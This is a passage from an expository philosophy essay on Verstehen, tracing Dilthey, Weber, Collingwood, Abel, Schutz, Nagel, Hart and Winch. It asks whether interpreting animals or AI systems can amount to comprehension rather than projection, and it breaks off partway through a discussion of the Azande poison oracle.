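# Verstehen and external projection: can interpreting a non-human system's behaviour be genuine comprehension?

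## The question and the argument behind it

*Verstehen*, the German word for understanding, is a technical term in philosophy and the social sciences for understanding an action by grasping the meaning or reasons it has for the one who acts. Its usual counterpart is *Erklären*, explanation, which accounts for an event by its causes or by a general regularity. Historians, philosophers and sociologists worked out the contrast for human beings. People now also interpret the calls of animals and the outputs of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, but it is much less clear whether they understand the animal or system, or only match its outputs to things they can observe and read their own concepts into the result.

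The sociologist Max Weber illustrates the difference with the example of a man chopping wood. It appears in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, published in German in 1921, after Weber's death, and in English in 1947. An observer could describe only the movements: the man's arms rise, the blade comes down, a log splits, and after some number of strokes he stops to rest. With enough such records, the observer could predict the next stroke quite well, and perhaps the next rest. Someone else sees the same strokes and knows whether the man is working for a wage, stocking up on firewood for himself, chopping for recreation or working off a fit of rage. The strokes could be identical in all these cases, but the man would be doing something different as far as he himself is concerned, and a record of the movements alone leaves that out.

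### Explanation and understanding

The German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey (1833–1911) used this difference to separate the human sciences from the physical ones. Don Martindale notes in his encyclopedia article *Verstehen* that Dilthey followed the historian Johann Gustav Droysen in dividing them sharply. In 1883 Dilthey wrote that the sciences of man, history and society deal with mental facts "which we seek not to master but primarily to comprehend". He gave the distinction its best-known form in an 1894 essay on psychology, where he wrote that we explain by intellect alone but that understanding takes "the cooperation of all the powers of the mind", as translated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Dilthey*.

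Those powers include feeling and willing, since for Dilthey a person's lived experience consists of emotions and volitions as well as beliefs. As a result, according to the historian of philosophy Frederick Beiser, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), we understand an episode in someone's life only when we see what part it plays in realizing that person's basic values. A physiologist might explain why the woodcutter's strokes slow down using laws of muscle fatigue that hold for any arm. Understanding the chopping, in Dilthey's sense, means finding its place in this man's life, for example as part of getting a household through the winter.

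In Martindale's account of the dispute, positivists denied that the human sciences need a method of their own. They held that the logic of explanation is the same in every field, even though techniques must adapt to the subject. The sociologist Theodore Abel later applied this line of criticism to Verstehen itself. Their opponents answered that we understand experience from within but know objects only from the outside.

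Weber combined interpretation with causal explanation, which Dilthey had set apart. Talcott Parsons, in his introduction to the English edition, describes a German tradition which assumed that anyone who studies action from the agent's point of view must give up general concepts. Weber kept the agent's point of view but rejected the assumption, because he thought causal claims about people need general concepts just as causal claims about nature do. He defined sociology as the interpretation of social action in order to explain its course and effects causally. On this definition, behaviour counts as action only in so far as the individual attaches a subjective meaning to it. Weber admitted that no sharp line divides such behaviour from mere reaction, and that much traditional conduct lies close to the border.

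### Weber's definitions

Weber distinguishes direct from explanatory understanding. Direct understanding is recognising by observation that a man is chopping wood, that somebody reaching for a door knob is about to shut the door, or that a shouting man is angry. Explanatory understanding identifies the motive by placing the act in a wider context of meaning. When someone writes down that twice two is four, we understand the proposition directly, and we understand why he writes it then and there once we know that he is balancing a ledger. The elements of such a context are related as means to an end, or as steps in a consistent train of thought. Parsons, in his notes to the translation, insists on distinguishing this from a system whose elements depend on one another causally.

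Even direct understanding involves more than observing movements. Someone who had never come across an axe or a fire could watch every stroke and not recognise that the person was cutting wood.

Weber treats even the clearest reading of someone's motives as only a "peculiarly plausible hypothesis" until somebody checks it against the course of events. People conceal their real motives even from themselves, and acts that look alike can spring from opposite motives. When a person's impulses conflict, an observer may understand each of them without knowing which the person will act on. Checking a reading is also hard, because experiments are seldom possible. The sociologist mostly compares cases that differ only in the motive in question or, failing that, asks what would probably have happened without it.

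An interpretation therefore has to meet two standards. It is adequate on the level of meaning when the parts of a course of conduct together form a typical complex of meaning according to "our habitual modes of thought and feeling". It is causally adequate when, judging from experience, the sequence will probably occur in the same way again. In Weber's example of a sum, the solution that is correct by our current norms of calculation is adequate on the level of meaning. A causally adequate account of the same sum concerns how likely people are to get it right or make one of the usual mistakes.

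Gresham's law satisfies both standards. According to the law, people hoard coins that the official rate undervalues and spend the others. This makes sense to anyone who thinks about money, and monetary statistics show that the undervalued coins do disappear from circulation. If the behaviour made no sense, even exact figures would show only what Weber calls an "incomprehensible statistical probability". The statistics are also necessary, because an intelligible motive may not have influenced anyone.

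Weber's standards are difficult to apply outside the human case because they measure adequacy of meaning by the interpreter's own habits of thought. This matters little when a sociologist interprets a woodcutter from the same country, since they share most of those habits. But if an agent's habits are quite unlike ours, a reading might strike us as entirely typical and predict well, yet have nothing to do with what the act means to the agent. Weber saw a similar problem among human beings. He wrote that the further another person's ultimate values are from our own, the harder it is to share in them imaginatively, and that sometimes we can only accept them as given.

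In brief remarks on non-human things, Weber held that we do not understand cells, but only observe how they function and generalize from that. He thought we do understand a machine, but only through the human purposes for which people make and use it, so what we understand is a fact about the people. He was less certain about animals. Many of them seem to react to commands and anger in ways that are not purely mechanical, but he thought we have either no reliable means of finding out their state of mind or at best very unsatisfactory ones. Parsons added in a note that language is perhaps the most important evidence of subjective states, and that no other species has even a primitive form of it. A conversational AI system fits awkwardly into this scheme because it is a machine that produces sentences.

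### Correlation, projection and comprehension

This report uses three terms for what an interpreter of such a system might be doing. *Correlation* is recording which outputs accompany which observable actions or circumstances, with no claim about what the outputs mean to the agent. *External projection* is assigning meaning to the outputs from outside, by mapping them onto observed actions or the interpreter's own concepts. *Comprehension* is grasping what an output or action means to the agent, rather than only predicting it.

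Correlation and projection are easy to confuse because both work from the outside, but either can occur without the other. A program could record a logging crew's shouts in a language it has no data on, and find that one shout nearly always comes just before a tree falls. It could then warn a visitor in time to step back. It would be projecting nothing, because it assigns the shout no meaning and would make the same prediction whether the shout was a warning, a boast or a prayer. A dog owner, by contrast, might hear his dog sigh and conclude that it is sorry about the quarrel at dinner. He would be projecting a meaning onto the sigh without correlating it with anything, since he has kept no record of when the dog sighs, and it may well sigh as often on peaceful evenings.

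In practice people usually do both. When the engineer who runs the program labels the shout "warning", she adds a purpose to the frequencies, drawn from her own experience of warnings. With loggers she is very likely right. A meaning is projected because of where it comes from, so it can still be true. But to comprehend the shout, the engineer would need more than a label that happens to fit. She would have to grasp what the shout means to the loggers, for instance that one who gave it when no tree was falling would have done something wrong, and that the others would tell him so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that positivist critics of Verstehen already had a general worry about projection between humans, because they thought it all too easy to project one's own cares onto other minds.

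Comprehension here means the interpreter's understanding of the system. Whether a whale or a language model itself understands anything is a separate question. A person can misread someone whose own understanding is perfect, so evidence that a system understands a great deal would not show that we understand the system. The two questions are connected in one case. If an output means nothing to the system that produces it, there is nothing to comprehend, so any argument that relies on this must also include a claim about what the output means to the system.

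### The argument from shared practice

Are there systems with which an interpreter can never get beyond projection? The following argument concludes that there are. It is reconstructed from the ideas of several authors, and no single author has put it forward in this form.

1. To understand an agent is to grasp its acts under the reasons or rules that count for it.
2. Such reasons and rules exist only in a practice.
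3. Only someone who could take part in the practice can grasp them.
4. Humans share no practice with the system in question.
5. Therefore, human interpretation of the system is external projection at best.

Premise 1 summarises the tradition of Dilthey and Weber. Its key words are "count for it". A planet's path fits an ellipse, but the ellipse is not a rule for the planet, because the planet cannot try to keep to it or notice that it has strayed. The woodcutter's wage, however, does count for the woodcutter as a reason to work. How an interpreter grasps such a reason is a separate question, and some authors hold that she must re-enact it by thinking it through in her own mind.

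The claim that reasons and rules exist only in a practice owes most to Ludwig Wittgenstein and to Peter Winch, who applied Wittgenstein's ideas to the philosophy of social science. A practice here is an activity that people can perform correctly or incorrectly, and whose standards they maintain by teaching and correcting one another. Earning a wage is an example. A man who swings an axe all day is not earning a wage if he lives where nobody hires or pays anyone.

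Premise 3 makes grasping a practice depend on whether the interpreter *could* take part in it. A historian meets this condition for a medieval monastery because, although she cannot enter it, she is the sort of creature the monks could have trained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a stronger claim from debates about anthropology, that one can master a society's concepts only by actually joining in its form of life. Premise 3 is compatible with Weber's remark that one need not have been Caesar to understand Caesar, but it rules out grasping practices that we could never have joined.

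The fourth premise is that humans and the system share no practice. Unlike the other premises, it is about a particular system, and its truth may vary between a dog, a sperm whale and a language model. A shared practice is a rule-governed activity in which interpreter and interpreted can both take part and correct each other. The premise is therefore true only if humans and the system could not take part in such an activity together, and the fact that they have not yet done so is not enough to establish it.

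Understood this way, the premises entail the conclusion. If a human interpreter grasped the system's reasons, those reasons would belong to a practice of the system's that she was capable of joining. But by premise 4, no practice is open to both of them, so any meaning she assigns must come from her side. If the system has no practice of its own, the conclusion follows from premise 2 alone, because the system then has no reasons or rules for anyone to grasp. The conclusion includes the words "at best" because an interpreter may stop short of projection and settle for correlation or a causal explanation. The argument allows that an observer might predict every one of the system's outputs and know the cause of each without comprehending any of them.

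## Understanding as reconstructing another's reasons

The oldest reading of premise 1 is that we grasp an agent's reasons by reconstructing its point of view and working out from there why the act made sense. The English philosopher R. G. Collingwood gave this idea its most exacting form in *The Idea of History* (published posthumously in 1946) and called the procedure re-enactment.

### Collingwood's historian

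Collingwood distinguished the outside of a historical event from its inside. When Julius Caesar led troops across the Rubicon in January 49 BC, the outside was everything describable in terms of bodies and their movements, such as the men crossing the river. The inside was the thought the event expressed, Caesar's defiance of the law of the Republic. New World Encyclopedia's *Robin George Collingwood* explains that a historian cannot observe past events directly or perceive other people's thoughts with her senses. She has to reconstruct both from evidence.

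The historian starts with the outside of an event. Suppose her sources place Caesar in Gaul on one date and in Rome on a later one, but don't mention a journey. She infers that he travelled from one to the other. Her picture of the past must have a definite place and time, and it must be consistent with everything else she knows, because there is only one history of the world.

Next she has to see the situation as Caesar saw it. His command in Gaul was running out, the Senate had told him to give up his army, and his enemies hoped to prosecute him once he was a private citizen. The law forbade governors to bring their armies into Italy. She must also leave out whatever Caesar could not have known, including who would win the war.

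Then she works through the decision as if it were her own. Caesar could disband his troops and face trial, keep negotiating, or march. She weighs these options given what Caesar wanted and believed, until she sees why marching seemed best to him. According to Collingwood, she then knows why Caesar crossed the Rubicon, without needing a general law about what governors do when senates threaten them.

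While thinking through Caesar's reasons, the historian can also judge them, and may decide that he overrated the danger of a trial. She still has to question her sources, corroborate what they report and watch for her own biases. A letter in which the Senate promised Caesar immunity would count against her reconstruction, however well its parts fitted together.

Collingwood also held that the historian revives Caesar's very act of thinking, as well as what Caesar thought. Robson (2024), in *Acts of Thought and Re-enactment in Collingwood's Philosophy of History*, says that commentators have mostly ignored this claim, and that almost all the others have rejected it. Robson asks how a thought that Carol has in the library on Wednesday could be identical with one that Harold has in his study on Thursday. If Collingwood were right, successful re-enactment could not be projection, because the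 historian's thought would be Caesar's. But premise 1 needs only the weaker claim that two people can think the same thing, so the historian still has to show that what she thinks matches what Caesar thought.

Collingwood limited re-enactment to thought. He believed that nobody can revive sensations and feelings once they have passed, and he excluded conduct that comes from appetite or impulse. He called it a superstition that humans are the only animals that think, but he doubted that thought determines much of any other animal's conduct. His method would therefore apply to an animal only to the extent that the animal acts on thoughts.

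### Empathy and its modern defence

Critics have often treated this kind of reconstruction as a form of empathy, and have read Dilthey the same way. The Dilthey scholar Rudolf Makkreel warns against equating Dilthey's Verstehen with empathy, and points out that Dilthey seldom used the German word for empathy, *Einfühlung* ("feeling into").

Theodor Lipps, a German philosopher and psychologist, made empathy central to the study of other minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* describes how he first used the concept to explain beauty. Lipps thought that looking at an object sets off experiences in us like those we have when we move our own bodies. Because our attention is on the object, we project these experiences into it and find it full of life. He explained our perception of other people similarly. When we see an angry face, we have an unnoticed tendency to imitate it,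 and so we see the anger in the face. As the encyclopedia notes, Lipps never explained why this is more than projection. The question is pressing because, on his theory, we also project experiences into things that have no mind, so a strong sense of life in an object is poor evidence that it has any inner life.

The philosopher Karsten Stueber, who also wrote the encyclopedia entry, has defended a more careful version of the idea since 2006. He separates basic empathy from re-enactive empathy. Basic empathy lets us recognise directly that someone is angry, or that an arm is reaching for a cup. Stueber connects it with mirror neurons, which are active both when we perform an action and when we watch someone else perform it. Some researchers object that this mirroring presupposes an understanding of what the other person is doing, and so cannot provide it. The neuroscientist Jean Decety argues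 that our brain's response to watching someone in pain tracks danger and aversion rather than how the pain feels.

Explaining why Caesar crossed a river requires re-enactive empathy, in which we imagine another person's perspective and think through their reasons. Basic empathy is not enough. Stueber's argument that we cannot do without re-enactive empathy starts from the claim that a belief or desire counts as a person's reason only against a background of their other relevant thoughts. A man's belief that it is raining is a reason for him to stay in, unless he also wants to get wet, has promised to meet someone, or thinks the rain will stop. But people have countless beliefs, and nobody has managed to state rules that pick out the relevant ones in every situation, a difficulty known as the frame problem. Since we do pick them out, Stueber concludes that we must be using a practical ability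 to re-enact the other person's thinking in our own minds.

The argument makes a good case that understanding reasons takes more than a list of laws about beliefs and desires. Its final step is less secure, because even if nobody can write down the rules of relevance, re-enactment need not be the only way to judge it. An experienced nurse may know which of a patient's worries matter because she has seen hundreds of patients, without imagining herself in the patient's place.

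The encyclopedia also reports the objection that re-enactment theorists ignore culture. The objection uses an example from Winch, who bases his account of understanding on rules. If understanding a medieval knight meant thinking exactly as he did, it is unclear how a modern interpreter could do so. Stueber replies that this shows only that re-enactment requires information about the knight's world. He accepts that re-enactment sometimes fails even with our contemporaries. We can read a school shooter's manifesto and still not see how its contents could be anyone's reasons for killing. We can then only explain the act from outside, by pointing to isolation or depression.

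### Abel's neighbour

Theodore Abel's 1948 article *The Operation Called Verstehen* examines what an interpreter does when re-enactment seems to succeed. Abel starts with an example similar to Weber's woodcutter. When the weather suddenly turns cold, Abel sees a neighbour get up from his desk, chop some wood, carry it indoors, light a fire and go back to work. He concludes that the man felt chilly and lit the fire to get warm. Abel then asks why this conclusion seems too obvious to need evidence.

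In his account, the interpreter does three things. He internalises the stimulus, turning "the temperature fell" into "he felt cold" by imagining how he himself would feel in the cold. He internalises the response in the same way, so that "he lit a fire" becomes "he wanted to get warm". Then he joins the two with the maxim that people who feel cold look for warmth. He knows this maxim from his own experience of being cold, not from studying the neighbour, and the behaviour seems obvious because it fits the maxim.

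Abel finds that we interpret statistics by the same procedure. Suppose fewer people in a farming community marry in years when the crops fail. We make sense of this almost at once by reasoning that a bad harvest lowers people's incomes, which makes them anxious, and that anxious people put off new commitments. But the figures do not measure anxiety. We supply it because we know what it is like to worry about money, and the figures could look the same if young men left the district to find work whenever the harvest was poor.

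Abel therefore allows that Verstehen can suggest hypotheses but denies that it can confirm them. The neighbour, for example, may have lit his fire because a guest was coming. The philosopher Carl Hempel similarly gave empathy a role only in discovering explanations. Recognising that I would have done what somebody else did, he argued, does not justify claiming that people of that type, or in that situation, will do it. According to Schutz's *Concept and Theory Formation in the Social Sciences* (1954), the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel added that imputing a motive involves two hypotheses, either of which could be false. One is that the person is in a certain state of mind, and the other is that this state is connected with the behaviour.

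If Abel's description is accurate, Verstehen is itself a kind of external projection. The interpreter observes a stimulus and a response and gives them a meaning taken from his own life. His interpretation of the neighbour is probably right, but only because the two of them are alike, and the procedure includes no check that they are. It can be applied just as easily to a thermostat. The temperature falls, the boiler lights, and the maxim about cold and warmth fits, although hardly anyone would say that the thermostat felt cold.

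This is also a problem for the argument from shared practice, whose conclusion was supposed to apply only to systems with which we share no practice. If interpreting a neighbour is already projection, the conclusion applies to everybody, and the argument does not show that whales or language models pose a special problem.

### Replies to Abel

Weber had already conceded much of what Abel says, since he too treated an unchecked interpretation as a hypothesis. In the case of the farming community, he would have looked for a district where the crops failed but incomes held up, to see whether people there still put off their weddings. Such a comparison can show whether money worries affect when people marry. It cannot fully answer the charge of projection, because someone has to recognise certain gatherings as weddings before anyone can count them.

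Alfred Schutz, a social theorist at the New School for Social Research, based his reply on this kind of prior recognition. He pointed out that a film camera could record every movement of a tribal pageant without showing whether the performers were holding a war dance, trading or receiving a friendly ambassador. Choosing not to do something can also be an action, as when a merchant refuses to sell at a certain price, and the camera may then have nothing to record.

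For Schutz, Verstehen is primarily how people experience the social world in everyday life, and only secondarily a method of social science. We see a neighbour making a fire, whereas Abel's analysis suggests that we see a body moving and then add a motive. We learned to see such things by growing up among other people, not by looking into ourselves. Other people can also check the results. When a jury decides whether a defendant acted with intent, the rules of evidence limit what it may consider, and a higher court can review the outcome. Even critics of Verstehen rely on it. To check a colleague's findings, a scientist has to know what the colleague was trying to find out and why the observation seemed relevant, and he does not learn this by observing the colleague's bodily movements.

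Schutz thought that Weber and the critics of Verstehen meant different things by calling it "subjective". The critics meant that it depends on the observer's private intuition, while Weber meant that it aims to find out what the actor means. Schutz agreed with the critics that a science could not be based on private intuition, but said he knew of no social scientist of stature who had proposed basing one on it.

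This is a strong reply in the neighbour's case. Abel learned to connect cold with fires in much the same way as his neighbour did, so he is not bringing in a foreign concept when he applies that connection. But the reply works because the two men live in a common social world. Schutz says that everyday understanding rests on an idealisation, the "reciprocity of perspectives", in which I assume that if we changed places, I would experience things in substantially the same way as you do. That assumption is reasonable for two neighbours but much less so for a man and a bat.

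Schutz also proposed the postulate of adequacy, which requires that if a real person acted as a social scientist's model describes, the act would be understandable in everyday terms to that person and the people around him. We could put Abel's interpretation to the neighbour, who might say that he just likes the smell of woodsmoke. His answer would not be final, since people can be wrong about their own motives, but it would be a correction from the agent himself. We have no comparable way to put an interpretation to an animal.

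McCarthy's (1972) *The Operation Called Verstehen* borrows Abel's title and takes Abel as its model of the positivist critic. McCarthy moves the problem from the interpreter's imagination to her access to the rules participants follow, often without reflecting on them. He thinks her account of these rules can be tested. If a group's activity follows the rules she describes, we can predict what its members will do when those rules apply. When a prediction fails, we may have the rules wrong, or something else may have interfered, as with any scientific hypothesis. But people, unlike planets, can also break the rules, so a prediction may fail even when we have the rules right. A chess player who moves a rook diagonally has broken a rule, and we can often tell from the other player's reaction.

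McCarthy's proposal allows the testing Abel wanted without reducing understanding to a feeling of obviousness. It also requires the interpreter to distinguish the agent's mistakes from mistakes in her own theory, and an agent can make mistakes only if some standard holds for that agent.

*Is Verstehen Scientific Understanding?* (Khalifa 2019) raises a different challenge, asking whether Verstehen differs from scientific understanding at all. Philosophers of science have recently developed accounts of what it takes to understand a natural phenomenon. Khalifa uses examples from educational psychology and anthropology to argue that there are initial grounds for thinking Verstehen must meet the conditions in these accounts too. Anyone who claims Verstehen is distinctive therefore has more to prove than its defenders have realised.

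Khalifa's claim is about necessary conditions, so Verstehen could still require something more. Understanding why Caesar crossed the Rubicon might take everything that understanding an eclipse takes, plus knowing what he had to gain. But if Khalifa is right, an interpreter cannot excuse a poor explanation by saying that she was looking for meaning instead. This matters for animals and AI systems, where a sympathetic reading is a tempting substitute for finding out how they work.

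### Nagel's bat

Thomas Nagel (not the Ernest Nagel of the dispute with Schutz) gave the best-known argument that we cannot take up the point of view of some animals. In his 1974 essay *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* he considers bats that navigate by echolocation, perceiving objects through the echoes of their high-pitched cries. A person can imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in his mouth and hanging upside down in an attic all day. Nagel objects that he learns from this only what it would be like for *him* to live as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat. His imagination has only human experience to work with, and humans lack the physical equipment to have a bat's experiences.

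Imagining oneself as a bat is the operation Abel described, applied to a creature less like us than his human neighbour. The interpreter links the bat's surroundings to its behaviour by supplying feelings of her own. Nagel allowed that we can ascribe general kinds of experience to bats, such as hunger, fear and a perception of where things are, on the basis of their bodies and behaviour, but he thought we cannot grasp the specific character of these experiences.

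Grasping an agent's reasons does not generally seem to require knowing what the agent's experience is like. If comprehension did require this, it would be impossible in the bat's case. A woman blind from birth, sitting in a car that stops at a red light, can know why the driver stopped, because she knows what a red light requires of drivers and what can happen to those who ignore it. She does not know what red looks like, but the driver's reason does not depend on that. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites a distinction that fits this case, between agential empathy, which re-enacts what someone believes and wants, and experiential empathy, which gives access to how things feel to them. Someone who never believed that the earth is flat can easily pretend to believe it, but imagining a new colour is much harder.

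The two kinds of empathy are not always separable. The encyclopedia gives an example from Monika Betzler and Simon Keller in which I can share your outrage at someone only if I can also re-enact your belief that he was rude to you, which takes some sense of what counts as rude. Understanding someone's reasons can also depend on sharing his feelings. If a man leaves a party because he cannot stand the noise, a guest who has never minded noise will know his reason but may badly underestimate how strong it was. By Dilthey's standard, which includes feeling, this guest understands less than she might. Comprehension of this kind comes in degrees, and we would reach only a low degree of it with a bat.

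An interpreter who gives up on the bat's experience might ask only about its reasons. When a bat chasing a moth swerves after it, the obvious reading is that the bat turned because it wanted the moth and the moth had moved. To re-enact this as a reason, on Stueber's account, she needs the rest of the bat's relevant outlook, such as whether it expects the moth to swerve again and whether it would give up if an easier one came by. The historian could answer such questions about Caesar from documents and from her own sense of what matters to an ambitious man. For the bat, the interpreter can turn to biology, but if she fills every gap with facts about nerves and reflexes, she has a causal explanation and no longer needs to mention reasons. If she relies instead on her own sense of what matters in a chase, she is projecting that sense onto the bat.

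She could avoid both outcomes if something in the bat's own behaviour showed that the turn could be right or wrong for the bat. A bat that misses a moth may circle back and try again, which looks like correcting a mistake. But the bat might only be responding to the next echo, and she can't determine which it is by imagining the chase from the bat's side.

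## Understanding as knowing one's way about in a shared practice

To say that a bat is correcting a mistake when it misses a moth and circles back, an interpreter would have to know what makes the miss a mistake for the bat. According to premises 2 and 3 of the argument from shared practice, standards for what counts as a mistake exist only in a practice, and only someone who could take part in that practice can grasp them. Both premises draw on Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953).

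### Rules and mistakes

Wittgenstein describes a teacher who has trained a pupil to write out series of numbers. When told to "add 2", the pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on correctly up to 1,000, but then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil says he was going on in the same way. The teacher cannot prove him wrong by pointing to the earlier numbers, because they fit both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1,000 and 4 from then on".

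The pupil's behaviour is regular throughout. An observer who found the second formula would predict every number, and her records alone would give her no reason to call any of them wrong. If the pupil then wrote 1,013, the observer would decide that her formula was wrong and look for another. The teacher, however, says that the pupil is wrong. Following a rule differs from behaving regularly because a departure from a rule can be a mistake that leaves the rule as it was, whereas a departure from a supposed regularity counts against that regularity.

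Fuller instructions would not be enough for the pupil, because he could misapply those too, and would then need instructions for applying them, and so on without end. Winch compared this with a story by Lewis Carroll, which Pettit (2000) retells in *Winch's double-edged idea of a social science*. Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept a conclusion that plainly follows from two premises. The Tortoise grants both premises but asks for a third, stating that the conclusion follows from them. Achilles supplies it, and the Tortoise asks for a fourth. The Tortoise never reaches the conclusion, because at some point a reasoner has to draw it without asking for another premise.

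Wittgenstein concluded that following a rule ultimately rests on a trained ability to go on correctly, not on a formula in the rule-follower's head. People who have this ability react to new cases in much the same way and treat certain departures as mistakes. This does not mean that the majority decides what is true. Hertzberg, in *The Idea of a Weltanschauung and Its Relation to Philosophy*, quotes Wittgenstein's remark that people agree in the language they use, while what they say in it is true or false. Wittgenstein's example is measurement. Measuring would not exist as an activity if people kept getting wildly different results for the same table, but their agreement does not determine the table's length.

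On this view an agent can follow a rule without being able to state it. Winch's test is whether there is a right and a wrong way of doing what the agent does. A child who says "I goed" and accepts the correction "I went" passes without knowing any grammar. Winch was reluctant to say that animals follow rules, although his test seems to allow it. He wrote that training merely conditions a dog to balance a lump of sugar on its nose until its master gives the word, whereas a person who has learned a rule knows the right way to go on. In the preface to the 1990 edition of his book he was less strict, and allowed for behaviour that is only analogous to following a rule.

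### Hart's traffic signal

In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied a similar contrast to whole societies. He imagined someone who watches a traffic signal in a busy street and says only that the traffic will probably stop when the light turns red. This observer treats the light as a natural sign, just as clouds are a sign of rain.

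Hart gave no figures, so the figures here are invented. Suppose the observer watches 100 cars reach the red light, and 97 stop. She records a 97 per cent regularity and expects about 97 of the next 100 to stop. A local driver beside her sees three violations, although the two agree about how every car moved.

She can refine her record. Suppose other drivers honked at two of the three cars, and the police pulled over one of those two. She then adds that drivers often honk at a car that keeps moving on red, and that the police sometimes stop it. Hart allowed that such an observer might learn a great deal about a group, and might even live among its members without getting into trouble. But in her record a violation is only a sign that hostility is likely to follow, whereas for the drivers it is a reason for hostility.

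The third car shows the difference most clearly. Nobody hooted at it or stopped it, so her record contains no consequence to mark it out. For the local driver, it broke the rule just as the other two did. Hart made the same point about legal duties. We can say without contradiction that a man had an obligation to report for military service even though he had bribed the police and had no chance of being caught. If "he had an obligation" meant "he was likely to suffer for disobeying", that statement would contradict itself.

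Hart said that people who accept a rule and use it to guide and criticise conduct take the internal point of view, while a mere observer takes the external one. Members of the group do not always take the internal view. Some drivers stop only because they fear a fine, and the observer's predictions come close to capturing how they see the light. If 20 of the 97 stopped only for this reason (another invented figure), the observer's tally would be the same.

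An outsider can also do more than tally behaviour. Hart described an observer who does not accept a group's rule herself but reports that the group accepts it, and so refers to how its members see their conduct. A visitor who thinks traffic lights are a waste of time can still know what a red light requires. An interpreter can therefore comprehend a practice, in the sense used here, without endorsing the standards she describes.

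The regularity still matters as evidence. If 97 of the 100 cars had driven through and no one had minded, it would be hard to believe that the street had a rule about red lights. Hart compared saying that someone has an obligation to calling "he is out" in cricket. Someone who makes that call presupposes that players, umpire and scorer will probably act accordingly, but is not predicting that they will. An interpreter of an unfamiliar group can reasonably begin by looking for regular conduct and for regular reactions when someone departs from it. She goes beyond correlation when she can say which rule the members think has been broken.

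### Winch on doing the same thing

In *The Idea of a Social Science and its Relation to Philosophy* (1958), Winch argued that an observer who tries to avoid the participants' rules cannot even count what they do, because counting requires deciding when two events are of the same kind. In the natural sciences, investigators decide this by their own rules, as astronomers do when they agree on which objects to call comets. Someone who studies people has to deal with both the rules of her own inquiry and the rules of the people she studies.

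One of the 97 cars at the red light may have stalled, in which case its driver did not stop for the signal, even though the car would look the same on camera as the others. The same act can also look different, as when one person votes by raising a hand and another by dropping a slip of paper into a box. Winch pointed out that a voter has to live in a society with a parliament and a government, and know how his mark on the paper bears on which government takes office. A researcher who reports a turnout of 60 per cent has therefore already used the voters' concept of voting, whatever statistical methods she applies afterwards.

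Winch extends this point with a parable from the Gospel of Luke, in which a Pharisee thanks God that he is not like other men, while a tax collector asks God for mercy. Winch thought that one could decide whether both men are praying only by considering what prayer is, and that this is a religious question. He concluded that a sociologist of religion is more like a scientist among fellow scientists than an observer studying a specimen, because she has to understand believers' standards before she can say what they are doing.

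Winch allowed researchers to use concepts that the participants do not use, provided that these depend on concepts the participants do use. Economists speak of "liquidity preference", the wish to hold wealth as cash. Most business people never use the term, but it makes sense only through concepts they do use, such as money, cost and risk. In a passage that Hertzberg quotes, Winch wrote that any more reflective understanding must presuppose the participants' unreflective understanding.

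This led Winch to criticise Max Weber, who had asked for interpretations that make sense and that the facts also confirm. Weber sometimes experimented with describing economic life from outside. In such a description, someone hands factory workers pieces of metal, which the workers hand to other people in return for objects. If a third party takes the metal away, people with helmets may come and give it back. Winch objected that Weber was no longer describing a social situation, because nothing in the description is a wage, a payment or a theft.

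Winch also denied that statistics could ultimately settle whether an interpretation is correct. If an interpretation is wrong, he wrote, we need a better interpretation, not something different in kind. An anthropologist who mistakes a tribe's magic for a clumsy attempt at science will not find her error by recording more accurately when the tribe performs its rites. She may suspect from the figures that something is wrong, but she cannot get the correct interpretation from them. Similarly, Winch said that understanding Chinese is different from knowing how likely its various words are to occur, and that a person could know all those probabilities without realising that Chinese is a language.

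Winch's criticism is a little unfair to Weber, who used statistics only to check whether a motive that makes sense was really at work. Statistics can often settle that question. Suppose one researcher thinks drivers stop at red lights because they accept the rule, and another thinks they stop because they fear the cameras. The city could switch the cameras off, tell everyone, and count how many drivers still stop. The count would help the researchers choose between the two interpretations because both already know what a traffic rule is, which they could not have learned by counting. Winch's objection applies fully only to an interpreter who treats successful prediction as proof that she has grasped the meaning.

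### Can a rule-follower be alone?

Rereading Winch's book four decades after it appeared, Pettit accepts its account of how we understand individuals but is much more critical of its claims about society as a whole. He agrees that we must see the rules in people's conduct and take part in their form of life, at least in imagination. He also agrees that explicit ideas are not enough, because the rules rest on practical habits. But Winch also held that sociologists can confirm their general laws by reflecting on what they already understand, roughly as logicians confirm a theory of valid reasoning. Pettit finds this extraordinary, since no amount of reflection on the concepts of work and crime will show that unemployment leads to crime. Winch conceded in 1990 that his final chapter contained serious distortions.

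Premise 2 depends on Winch's argument that standards require other people. If I alone decide whether I am using the word "regular" correctly for shapes, then any shape I call regular is regular. I can never be wrong, so I say nothing about a shape by calling it regular. Winch concluded that there must be others who could point out my mistakes.

Pettit thinks that this moves too quickly. A solitary person might notice that some conditions are better for judging than others, and treat her judgements in bad conditions as open to correction. A castaway might sort berries into edible and poisonous at dusk, then check the piles in the morning because she knows she sees badly in poor light. She seems to have a standard that she can fail to meet, though nobody is there to correct her. A follower of Winch would reply that she learned to sort and check things as a child, among other people, and that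 the relevant case is someone alone since birth. Pettit claims only that Winch has not shown it to be logically impossible for such a person to follow rules. He adds that, as a contingent fact about our species, other people do provide the checks that allow us to follow rules.

If he is right, premise 2 is well supported for human beings but is not a truth about rules as such. The argument from shared practice needs the stronger version, because it applies the premise to non-human agents. An animal that lived alone might still check and correct its own performance. We would have to observe animals to find out whether any do, since showing that an animal has no community would not settle the question.

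### The Azande oracle

Winch's best-known example concerns the Azande of central Africa, whom the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard studied in the late 1920s and described in *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937). When a Zande wanted to know whether a neighbour had bewitched him, he could consult the poison oracle. An operator gave poison to a chicken and put the question so that the bird's death would mean one answer and its survival the other. He often checked the result with a second chicken, reversing the question so that the opposite outcome would give the same answer. If the two trials conflicted, or if events later proved the oracle wrong, the Azande might blame bad poison, a broken taboo or witchcraft.

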